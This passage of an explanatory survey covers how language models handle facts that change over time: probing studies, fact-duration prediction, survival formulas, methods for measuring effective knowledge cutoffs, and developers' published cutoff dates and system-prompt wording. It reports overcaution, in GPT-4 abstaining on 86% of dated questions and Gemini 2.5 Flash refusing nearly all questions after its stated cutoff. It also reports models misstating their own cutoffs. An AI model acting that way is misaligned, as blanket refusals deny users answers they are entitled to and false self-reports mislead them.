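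The reproduction most strongly supports MuLan's accuracy result, since all three Gemma models also scored much lower on mutable facts than on either immutable class. Confidence was lower too, although the gap between mutable facts and the control shrank to 0.01 at 12 billion parameters. Mutable facts were easier to update in some models but not in others. Dey and colleagues did not repeat the probe, so the evidence for an internal sign of mutability depends on the original experiment and on later work with other data.

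### Whether a model uses the sign when it answers

A successful probe shows that a model's internal representations contain the information, but the model may not use it to produce an answer. One way to test whether it does is to remove the information and see whether the answers change.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tried this with a narrower property, whether a fact has changed since the model's training. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, such as who coaches the football club PSG in 2026. A separate probe for each of six models identified the changed facts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based on the model's uncertainty averaged 0.49 to 0.54.

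This is surprising because a model cannot know about a change that happened after its training data ended. The probe presumably depends on something that tends to accompany change, such as how long the last known coach had been in the job. It may also depend on the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues limited this effect by testing only years after each model's cutoff, but a question about 2026 is still more likely to involve a new coach than one about 2024.

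They also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher score for change. They conclude that the probe detects what each model knows. However, each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so a probe that mainly compared the year in the question with that cutoff could produce the same pattern.

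To test whether the models use the sign, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference between the representations behind outdated and correct answers. Removing this difference changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and between 4% and 9% of answers from three other models. Amplifying it made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested. The sign can therefore affect an answer, but these models seem to use it little.

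The experiment has two limits. Elbadry and colleagues removed a difference taken from questions about heads of government, rather than the pattern their probe had learned, so some of the information may have remained. They also checked whether the name changed in short answers, which gives little evidence of whether the sign affects a model's decision to add a caveat or to search.

Other outdated answers may be hard for a probe to detect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied changes of office that four models could have learned about in training. When a model could produce the newer name, it still gave the older one a higher probability in 4% to 10% of cases. A probe trained to find these cases reached an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66 on people and organizations that were not in its training data.

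When Hossain and colleagues put a date from the new holder's term before the question, the models switched to the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases, compared with only 15% to 42% when the prompt told them to answer with the most up-to-date fact. However, the researchers knew which date to supply, and adding a date cannot produce a name that the model never learned.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested how a year in the prompt affects the answer. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and changed the year to 2020, when it is Juventus. They found that the year changes how the model represents the player's name. When they copied that representation from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the answer for the first year became more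 likely and the answer for the second less likely. The likelihood of answers for other years hardly changed. Information about the year also reaches the end of the prompt directly, and most answers depend on both this route and the one through the name.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, switched off one or two attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. In the small model Phi-3 mini, the average probability of the right answer for a given year fell from 35.4% to 26.0%. The drop was smaller in two larger models, and for unchanging facts the probability moved by less than one percentage point in all three. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, suppressed 31 internal features related to years in a small Gemma model. The model then shifted from answers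 that state a year, such as "In 2024, X won", towards answers such as "most recently, X won".

Most people who ask who the finance minister is do not mention a year, so the answer depends on the year the model treats as current. Fine-tuning the model or putting a date in the system prompt often changes that year only partly. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models to treat a different year as current, but the year implied by the models' verb tenses matched the new year in only one of them.

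## Predicting how long a fact will stay true

Even with today's date, a model needs to estimate how long a fact is likely to stay true to determine whether its answer is out of date. Labeling a fact "mutable" helps little, because the label covers both share prices and heads of state. After six months, a share price from the training data is almost certainly wrong, while the head of state is probably still the same person.

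### The simplest model

Suppose that a fact lasts $T$ years on average and that its risk of ending is the same every day, however long it has already lasted. With $T = 5$, the risk on any one day is about 1 in 1,800. The fact still holds after $t$ years only if it has survived every day so far, and multiplying the daily chances gives, very nearly,

$$S(t) = e^{-t/T}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance that the fact still holds. These values are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

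| Average duration $T$ | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.002 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 year | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 years | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50 years | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Since $T$ is an average, many facts stop being true sooner. With $T = 5$, half of them stop being true within about three and a half years. In the invented country X, where the finance minister had a one in three chance of losing the post each year, $T$ is about two and a half years.

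Search engines had this problem long before language models did, because they keep copies of web pages that later change. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) used the same formula for the chance that a copy is still current, with a separate rate for each page. They collected data from 270 websites for more than four months and report that the formula described real pages well. A search engine can revisit a page to count how often it changes, but a language model has to estimate the rate from what it has learned about the fact.

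### Learning durations from Wikidata and the news

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a program for a task they call *fact duration prediction*. They define a fact's duration as how long it remains true. For example, the fact that Athens had hosted the last Summer Olympics remained true for four years.

The training examples came from two existing datasets. One contains 11,708 training facts from Wikidata, and a fact's duration is the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. For example, the businessman Patrick Burns lived in Oshawa, Ontario, from 1856 to 1878, so that fact has a duration of 22 years. The other dataset contains 24,089 training sentences from CNN and the Daily Mail that state a duration, such as one about Jorge Ramos's 24 years as the face of Univision's news.

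Wikidata is an imperfect record of when facts change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, checked 200 changes to the entries of Premier League footballers and found that only about 9% reflected a change in the world. The rest added older information or corrected mistakes. Zhang and Choi's labels are safer than a count of edits because they are based on the dates when facts began. But if Wikidata omits an officeholder, the previous holder's term will look too long.

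The predictor is based on BERT, a 2018 encoder trained to fill in blanks. Zhang and Choi turned each question and answer into a statement and added the word "lasting" and two blanks, since a duration needs at least a number and a unit. A small network then converted BERT's representation of the blanks into a prediction. One version assigned probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries, and another gave a single number.

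They tested the predictor on SituatedQA, a set of real search questions whose answers depend on the date. It came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the questions, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. The mean error was still above eight years, so the remaining third must have missed by about 20 years on average. Training on Wikidata alone worked far better here than training on news alone. The news sentences were more useful for predicting how long general events last, such as a college tour.

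### Lowering confidence in old answers

The predictor's output becomes useful when it changes how far a system trusts its own answer. If $c$ is the system's original confidence and $m$ is the time since its training, the adjusted confidence is

$$c_m = c \times \sum_{d \ge m} P(d)$$

where $P(d)$ is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for the duration $d$. The sum is the chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap. Suppose, as an invented case, that a system is 80% confident in an answer and three years have passed. The predictor gives a 10% chance to a duration of one year, 30% to two years, 40% to five and 20% to ten. The chance of lasting three years or more is 60%, so confidence falls to 48%.

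Zhang and Choi tried this with two systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answered from its weights, and DPR looked up passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. By 2021, the answers to 157 of the 322 test questions had changed. T5 matched the 2018 answers on 36% of questions but the 2021 answers on only 17%, and DPR's results were almost the same.

To measure whether confidence matched accuracy, the researchers sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This measure is called the *expected calibration error*, and a perfect score is 0.

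| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| The same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| A reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Using predicted durations reduced the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Zhang and Choi's introduction gives the reduction as 50% to 60%, which is true only of T5. Much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, since lowering confidence equally for every answer achieved nearly two thirds of the gain for T5 and almost nine tenths of it for DPR. The adjusted scores were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. T5's AUROC stayed at 0.77, and DPR's rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

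The predictions were also useful for deciding when to search. One system used T5 to answer unless there was at least a 50% predicted chance that the answer had changed, in which case it used a version of DPR that searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The system searched for 46% of questions and answered 20.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when it searched for every question.

Zhang and Choi also gave the questions to GPT-4, with a cutoff of September 2021 and the current date in its system prompt. They report that it abstained on 86% of them, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed between 2018 and 2021. But they counted any reply that mentioned the cutoff or real-time information as an abstention, so some of these replies may have contained an answer with a date. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small systems that were wrong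 most of the time and covered a single gap of three years.

### Facts that were already old

Zhang and Choi counted time from the end of training and ignored how old a fact already was by then. One of their test questions is when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. The dataset's answer is 2010 as of 2018 and March 2021 as of 2021. The predictor gave the 2010 answer a duration of ten years, which is longer than the three years from 2018 to 2021, so the system kept its confidence in an answer that was already eight years old in 2018.

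If the risk of ending really were constant, ignoring the age would do no harm, because an old fact would be as likely as a new one to last another three years. A more general formula, the Weibull distribution, allows the risk to change with age:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the timescale. When $\kappa$ is 1, the formula is the same as the simple one. The risk rises with age if $\kappa$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The chance that a fact of age $a$ lasts a further $m$ years is $S(a+m)/S(a)$. These illustrative figures use $\tau = 5$ years:

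| Risk of ending | Chance that a new fact lasts three years | Chance that an eight-year-old fact lasts three more |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with age ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Constant ($\kappa = 1$) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rises with age ($\kappa = 2$) | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) studied 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records and found that the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it usually was to be replaced. This was true in every Wikipedia group that had any changes and in nine of ten medical groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients receive on fixed schedules that end.

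The Wikipedia result may reflect editing more than changes in the world. The opening sentence of an article lasted a median of 43 days, and many of the replacements were presumably rewordings. The risk of change can also fall over time because a group mixes short-lived and durable facts. The short-lived facts change first and the durable ones remain, so the group's risk falls even if each fact's risk is constant.

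Political scientists have disagreed about the same question for governments. Alt and King (1994), in *Transfers of Governmental Power*, found that a cabinet's risk of ending was constant over most of its life, while the risk for leaders in countries with cabinet government was more likely to rise than to fall. They were replying to one study that found a rising risk for cabinets and another that found a falling risk for leaders. A predictor would therefore have to learn the pattern for each kind of fact, and would need the date each fact began. The data Elbadry and colleagues used for their probe would be suitable because it records the start and end dates of each term of office.

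### Scheduled and unscheduled change

Much of the risk that an elected officeholder will change falls on dates known in advance. In *A Unified Model of Cabinet Dissolution in Parliamentary Democracies* (1990), King, Alt and colleagues separately treated governments that lasted until about the constitutional limit, because an election ends them whether or not they were in trouble. *Constitutional Power and Competing Risks*, a study of governments in eastern and western Europe, reports that constitutional rules strongly affect how a government's risk of ending changes over its life.

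A known election date can matter a lot when predicting how long a fact will stay true. Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister for 16 years when he lost his bid for a fifth consecutive term, as Treisman (2026) reports in *5 things to know about Péter Magyar, Hungary's new prime minister*. Four terms in 16 years means an election about every four years, so one in 2026 was foreseeable. It took place on April 12, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026).

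Suppose a hypothetical model's training data ends in June 2025. The data could include the fact that an election is due in spring 2026, but not who will win. If Orbán has an even chance of surviving the election and a separate risk of leaving of about 5% a year, the chance that he is still in office $t$ years after the cutoff is $e^{-0.05t}$ before a new government can take over, and half of that afterwards.

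| Date of the question | Constant rate, $T = 5$ | Estimate that includes the election | Actual prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.96 | Orbán |
| End of June 2026 | 0.82 | 0.48 | Péter Magyar |

The constant rate makes the model slightly too doubtful in March and much too confident in June. Guidance such as OpenAI's Model Spec should determine how a probability of 0.48 affects the wording of an answer, but the model would at least have a specific reason for doubt.

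The old answer, "Orbán is the prime minister," also stayed true for 27 days after the election, until Magyar took office on May 9 (Muller, 2026, *Magyar sworn in as Hungary's prime minister*). During those days, a good answer would have added that Orbán had lost.

An election calendar would not have predicted the United Kingdom's latest change of prime minister. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on July 20, 2026, three days after the Labour Party confirmed him as its leader at a special conference (Associated Press, *The Latest*, 2026). He was the country's seventh leader in ten years (ABC News, *Andy Burnham to become UK's next prime minister*, 2026). Seven leaders in ten years means six changes, or one about every 20 months. At that rate, a prime minister has a 74% chance of still being in office after six months and a 55% chance after a year. Six changes are too few for a precise estimate,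 but they suggest that $T = 5$ would be far too long for this office.

Changes also come in clusters. If the 15 ministers in a cabinet, each with $T = 5$, left independently, about three would have gone after a year, and the chance that none had gone would be 5%. In practice, a new government may replace nearly all of them on one day, while in a quiet year most of them stay. The formula can therefore give the right chance for each minister but a badly wrong one for the whole list. A model that learns of a change of government should become less confident about every minister.

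### Later work on durations

The idea of an expiry date for information is older than Zhang and Choi's study. Goel, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Chronocept*, trace it to a 2012 system that sorted tweets into ones to read now, ones to read later and expired ones. Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, point out that context can change how long a statement stays valid, as when a later message postpones an appointment. They ask a model whether the added context lengthens, shortens or doesn't change that time.

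Goel and colleagues replaced the single duration with a curve that can rise before it falls, which suits a statement about something that has not started yet. Students drew these curves for 1,778 short texts written by OpenAI's o1. Goel and colleagues treat the curve's height as the chance that a statement is true at a given moment, and the area under it as the chance that the statement stays true throughout a period. But if a statement is certain to hold for ten days, the area is 10, which cannot be a probability. The curves may still show when a statement is most likely to be true, but they cannot simply replace $S(t)$.

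Others have kept the rate constant over time but varied it by type of fact. *HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed outdated facts from databases of events before using them to predict new events. It gave frequently updated facts one half-life and the remaining facts another. All five prediction methods tested improved on all three databases, but the gains ranged from 0.01 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. On simulated data, Karhade found that using a single rate for all facts reduced a score for finding current facts from 0.274 to 0.015. Separate rates brought the score back to 0.260, still slightly below the result of ignoring age.

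Much of the work from 2026 concerns what an assistant remembers about its user. For *STALE* (2026), a test of such memories, researchers asked a language model for the latest date on which a fact about a user could plausibly still apply. The prompt tells the model to calculate the date if the user gave a duration, to use common sense for temporary conditions, and to choose a date far in the future for changes like a move to a new city.

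*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) gives each type of fact its own lifetime, which grows if the user mentions the fact again. Where a user had lunch today has a lifetime of two days, after which the correct response is to abstain. This seems too strict for the question "Where did you grab lunch with Sarah?", because the answer is still true after two days. Only the word "today" goes out of date, and giving the date instead would solve that.

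Assistants that use tools must also decide whether to look something up again or rely on an earlier result. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes a test with more than 1,800 conversations in 76 kinds of situation, in which people judged whether the assistant should check again or answer directly. The models sometimes relied on outdated results and sometimes rechecked things that were unlikely to have changed. Telling them how much time had passed did not make their choices match people's.

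An assistant with a separate memory can avoid much of this guesswork by replacing a stored fact whenever a newer one arrives. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval returned outdated values 15% to 40% of the time on four tests, and that a memory built to track replacements reduced this to about zero. This works only if the newer fact reaches the memory, so a model that relies only on what it learned in training still has to estimate how long a fact will stay true.

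## Whether the cutoff date a model states is accurate

Estimating whether a fact still holds requires knowing when the model's knowledge ends, and that date is hard to establish. When a reply begins "as of my training data in June 2025", the reader has to trust that the model's knowledge of the subject extends to that month. Often it ends earlier, and many models also misstate the cutoff date their developer published.

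### How a model comes to state a date

The simplest way to give a model its cutoff is to write it in the system prompt. Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced on the website Tabbit, includes a line for this: "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025." Another line gives the year as 2026, with an instruction to use the current date in search queries. The year becomes wrong every January unless the developer's software fills it in, as Tabbit recommends. The cutoff becomes wrong if a developer switches to a newer model and keeps the old prompt.

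Some companies give the model its cutoff date. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a web guide, MiniMax includes a cutoff of January 2026 in the template that formats conversations with its M3 model. Alibaba's system prompts for recent Qwen models give the cutoff only as "2026", which is too vague to be useful. One version of Qwen3.5 Plus dates from February 15, 2026, so its training data can cover at most about six weeks of that year. If it says in November that something is true "as of 2026", a reader will probably assume its knowledge is much more recent than it is.

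A developer can also teach the model its cutoff date by fine-tuning it on examples of correct answers to questions about the cutoff. Without such examples or a prompt that states the date, the model has to guess from its training text. The guess is likely to be too early because the last months before the cutoff have the least text.

Another source of error is text written by other chatbots. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021 as their cutoff, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers, although all four were trained on text about later events. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, whose replies soon spread across the web. The other models probably learned the date from those replies, but the tests cannot confirm this.

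*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* also reports that Qwen's maintainers have called self-reported cutoffs unreliable because developers do not train models to identify themselves. It does not name the maintainers or say where they wrote this, so the remark is weak evidence. The measurements described below are much stronger evidence that self-reported cutoffs are unreliable.

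### Dating a model by the text it finds familiar

A model's *effective cutoff* for a subject or source is the date up to which tests show that the model knows it, so one model can have several. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks a model for tax advice. The model's advertised cutoff is 2023, but the tax code it knows best is from 2022.

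Their method uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They gave a model the first 512 tokens of every version and measured the perplexity. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, averaged the rest and rescaled the averages:

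$$r_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

Here $P_m$ is the average perplexity for month $m$, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest monthly averages. The result is 0 for the month whose versions the model predicts best, and that month is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some curves are nearly flat around their lowest point, so the cutoff is often a range of months.

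New news articles keep appearing and old ones rarely change, so the researchers looked for the month when perplexity starts to rise, using 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For three models trained on the Pile, a public collection with web pages up to 2020, perplexity rose in early 2020, as expected.

The Wikipedia results were less tidy:

| Model | Wikipedia copy that developers included | Other web pages up to | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
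|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None | February 2023 | About January 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years earlier than the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's site from the training data, yet the model still most closely matched Wikipedia versions from around January 2020.

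### Why old versions win

Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for copies of the articles, matched each copy to the closest monthly version, and found two causes for these gaps.

Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes new collections of web pages, but these collections contain a lot of old text. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and may never update them, so a collection from 2023 includes versions from as early as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data predated 2023.

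The second cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text, but their programs miss copies with trivial differences. FalconRW's data contains two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. Exact copies also survive. One version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler appears ten times in RedPajama's web data. The official Wikipedia copy usually contains each article once, so the older copies of an article outnumber the official one.

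The Pile's builders avoided this problem by deliberately including their Wikipedia copy three times. Pythia's developers also trained a second version of the model on the Pile after removing duplicates, including the deliberate ones. In that version, the clear low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This is good evidence that the number of copies matters, and it suggests that deliberately repeating the newest version of a source could remedy the problem.

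RedPajama may still have learned facts from after 2019, since its training data included Wikipedia as of March 2023. A model may assign a higher probability to the old wording of an article and still answer a question about a newer fact. The risk of an outdated answer is greatest where the old and new versions contradict each other, as with the changes of office that Hossain and colleagues studied.

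The method also requires a model's token probabilities, and checking the result requires the model's training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says that the team could not verify its findings for models with unpublished data as it could for OLMo, Ai2's open model. Those unverified findings date the Wikipedia knowledge of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to long before their release, and that of Google's first Gemma to roughly 2021.

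### Asking about the news

LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers, so it works with closed models such as Claude and Gemini. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used the language model DeepSeek V3 to draft about 8,400 questions. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

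That leaves about seven questions for each week. A model must answer briefly or write "I don't know", and DeepSeek V3 then scores the answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two people. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for one and 0.83 for the other, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

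The researchers then put a model's scores in date order and look for lasting drops with an algorithm called PELT. It divides the scores into segments, each with its own average, and looks for the division with the lowest cost. In the usual version for detecting changes in an average, the cost is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\;\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{segment } j}\left(y_i - \bar{y}_j\right)^2 + \beta k$$

where $y_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average of segment $j$ and $k$ is the number of boundaries. The first part measures how far the scores lie from their segment's average. The penalty $\beta$ for each boundary stops the algorithm from starting a new segment after every unlucky week. A few lucky guesses do little harm. In a check on one model, 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff got full marks, and the drop was still obvious.

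The original paper, from November 2025, covers 35 models. Pęzik and colleagues have since added others to an online leaderboard, including the last three in this table:

| Model | Cutoff the model states | Cutoff listed for the developer | Drops in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
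| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Not given | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not given | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |

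The paper lists a developer's cutoff for 23 models. Six of them stated the same month as the developer, and the other 17 stated an earlier date. All four Llama models were among the six, which suggests that Meta supplied the date in a prompt or in fine-tuning.

These early dates can make dated claims false, as with the invented finance minister. gpt-oss-120b answers questions about news up to September 2023 fairly well but gives its cutoff as September 2021. If it wrote "As of September 2021, the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak", it would be attaching its mistaken cutoff date to a name it does know. The claim would be false because Sunak took office in October 2022.

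The developers' dates were closer but tended to be too late. For the 22 models with a single listed date, the last drop came a median of three months before that date. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was nine months, so the model would overstate how recent its knowledge is even if it repeated Meta's date correctly.

### What a drop in the scores means

A model can score low because it declines to answer or because it does not know the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which states a cutoff of July 2024, scored exactly 0 in every month from July to December 2024 and refused 99% of the questions after its last drop in score. It may have learned to decline anything after July 2024, whatever its training data contained. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals for this reason, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a model that refuses also lacks the knowledge. Grok 4 stated a cutoff in late 2023 but still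 answered questions about the following year well, so a wrong stated date does not always lead to refusals.

The earlier of two drops is especially hard to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that it may mark the end of a first phase of training, with thinner updates afterwards. However, 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023. It would be a strange coincidence if all nine developers had ended a training phase that month. A common cause seems more likely, such as harder questions from March 2023 onwards or a change in the web text available to everyone.

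Claude Sonnet 4 also recovered after its first drop. Its average fell to 0.54 for April 2024 but was 1.21 for November 2024, slightly above its average for 2021, so its knowledge did not end in February 2023.

A model's knowledge can also fade over several months. GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on events of May 2024, 0.91 on those of July, 0.51 on those of September and 0.03 on those of December. OpenAI states a cutoff of September 30, 2024, but the model earned only about a quarter of the available marks for that month, so giving the cutoff to the day suggests far more precision than the scores support.

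Smaller models' knowledge of events ends earlier. Llama 3.1's last drop is in March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and in September 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version, although Meta gives both the same cutoff. The two sizes of Gemma 3 in the test differ by four months. Smaller models probably need more coverage of an event to learn it. *Dated Data*, by contrast, found that size hardly affected the date. The familiar version of Wikipedia was the same in Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters. The news questions are the better guide for dating an answer, because they test whether the model can produce a fact.

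The questions in LLMLagBench are all about news, and all the sources are in English. Two British newspapers, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, supplied about half of them. A model might know about celebrity deaths up to December 2024 but a country's tax rules only as of 2022, as in Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical example, and LLMLagBench would not detect the difference. The benchmark's developers plan versions for individual countries, starting with Poland.

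Some of the apparent errors may also come from errors in the lists of cutoffs. The paper gives July 2025 as the developer's cutoff for Kimi K2, a date taken from a third-party site. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* says the first version of Kimi K2 came out that same month and gives its cutoff as December 2024, based on the model marketplace OpenRouter. LLMLagBench found a drop in January 2025, so the December date is probably right.

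### The dates that developers publish

OpenAI gives one cutoff for each model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* lists GPT-5.1 as released in November 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, and GPT-5.2 as released a month later with a cutoff of August 31, 2025. A new version can therefore add eleven months of knowledge or none, as with GPT-5.1, which has the same cutoff as GPT-5.

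Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it released in May 2026, and directs developers to its search tool for anything later. It lists the same month for every Gemini model since 2.5. But models with the same published cutoff can differ in how recent their knowledge is. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions correctly about news up to June 2024, while Gemini 3 Pro did so for news up to late that year.

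For Anthropic's models, the guide's list shows a shrinking gap between the reliable cutoff and the end of the training data:

| Claude model | Reliable cutoff | End of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* confirms the last row. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again gives the same month, June 2026, for both dates. This is a little surprising, because the final months before a cutoff should still have the least text. Anthropic's definition of the reliable cutoff does not mention a test, so an outsider cannot tell whether newer models learn the last months better or Anthropic now sets the date differently.

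The results for Opus 4.5 give some reason for caution. It averaged 1.50 on the news questions for December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and 0.14 for May 2025, the month of its reliable cutoff. Refusals may account for some of that decline. The newest model on the leaderboard came out in December 2025, so the leaderboard provides no check on the dates of the current Claude models.

The two kinds of date are also easy to confuse. Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. The guide gives August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data. The January date is hardly possible for a model that, by its own account, came out on January 17.

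Anthropic's *Models overview* now shows a single date, June 2026, for the company's current models and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for the two separate dates. In October 2026, the Transparency Hub (2026) entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 described the kinds of training data but gave no dates for them.

Some jurisdictions now require developers to disclose dates for their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it, issued in July 2025, includes the latest date on which the provider acquired or collected data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish the period in which they collected their training data and whether collection is continuing.

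These rules concern when a developer collected the text, which can be years after someone wrote it. RedPajama's developers could have truthfully reported a collection date in 2023, even though the version of Wikipedia their model predicts best is from 2019.

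## Anthropic's published instructions to Claude about its cutoff

Developers know when a model's training data ends, so they can tell the model that date and how to account for it. Anthropic publishes much of what it tells Claude, and the record goes back more than two years. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps place a system prompt before every conversation, partly to supply the current date. In August 2024, the software developer Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the company had begun to publish these prompts and had dated the first ones July 12. The prompts apply only to the apps, so a company that builds its own product on Claude has to supply the date and the cutoff itself.

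### How the wording grew

In the 2024 prompt for Claude 3 Opus, published in its *system prompts*, Anthropic used one sentence to tell Claude to answer questions about events before and after August 2023 as a highly informed person in August 2023 would if they were talking to someone from today's date, and to let it mention this when relevant. Anthropic has kept a version of that sentence ever since and has added rules for particular cases.

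| Model and date of prompt | Cutoff given | What to do about current news | What to do about events after the cutoff that a user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, July 2024 | August 2023 | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | April 2024 | Don't speculate; refer the user to up-to-date sources | Discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | January 2025 | Admit that it can't know what happened after the cutoff | Neither agree nor deny |
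| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | January 2025 | Search without asking permission | Search |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May 2025 | Give the latest known information, warn that it may have changed, mention the search tool | Avoid agreeing or denying |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | January 2026 | As for Opus 4.5, and give a warning wherever newer information could replace what it knows | Neither confirm nor deny what it can't verify without search |
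| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | May 2026 | As for Fable 5 | As for Fable 5, except for one event that Anthropic describes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | June 2026 | As for Fable 5, and admit when it can't verify a name or figure | As for Fable 5 |

After Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic updated the Opus 5 prompt on November 9, 2026, to list that model among the newest, but left the cutoff passage as it was in July (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

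Anthropic has dropped some useful rules from its prompts. One version of the Claude 3.5 Haiku prompt limited caveats to one sentence per reply and told Claude not to mention both its cutoff and its possible mistakes in the same reply. Another version told Claude to answer questions about events just before the cutoff, such as the US election of November 2024, but to add that its information might be limited. That rule makes sense because models know little about the last months before their cutoff. The 2026 prompts have only a general rule about uncertain memories.

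In the same archive, Claude 3.5 Haiku's cutoff is July 2024 in the prompt for text conversations and December 2024 in the prompt for conversations with images. Unless Anthropic used two different models, at least one of these dates is a mistake.

### An informed person from the month of the cutoff

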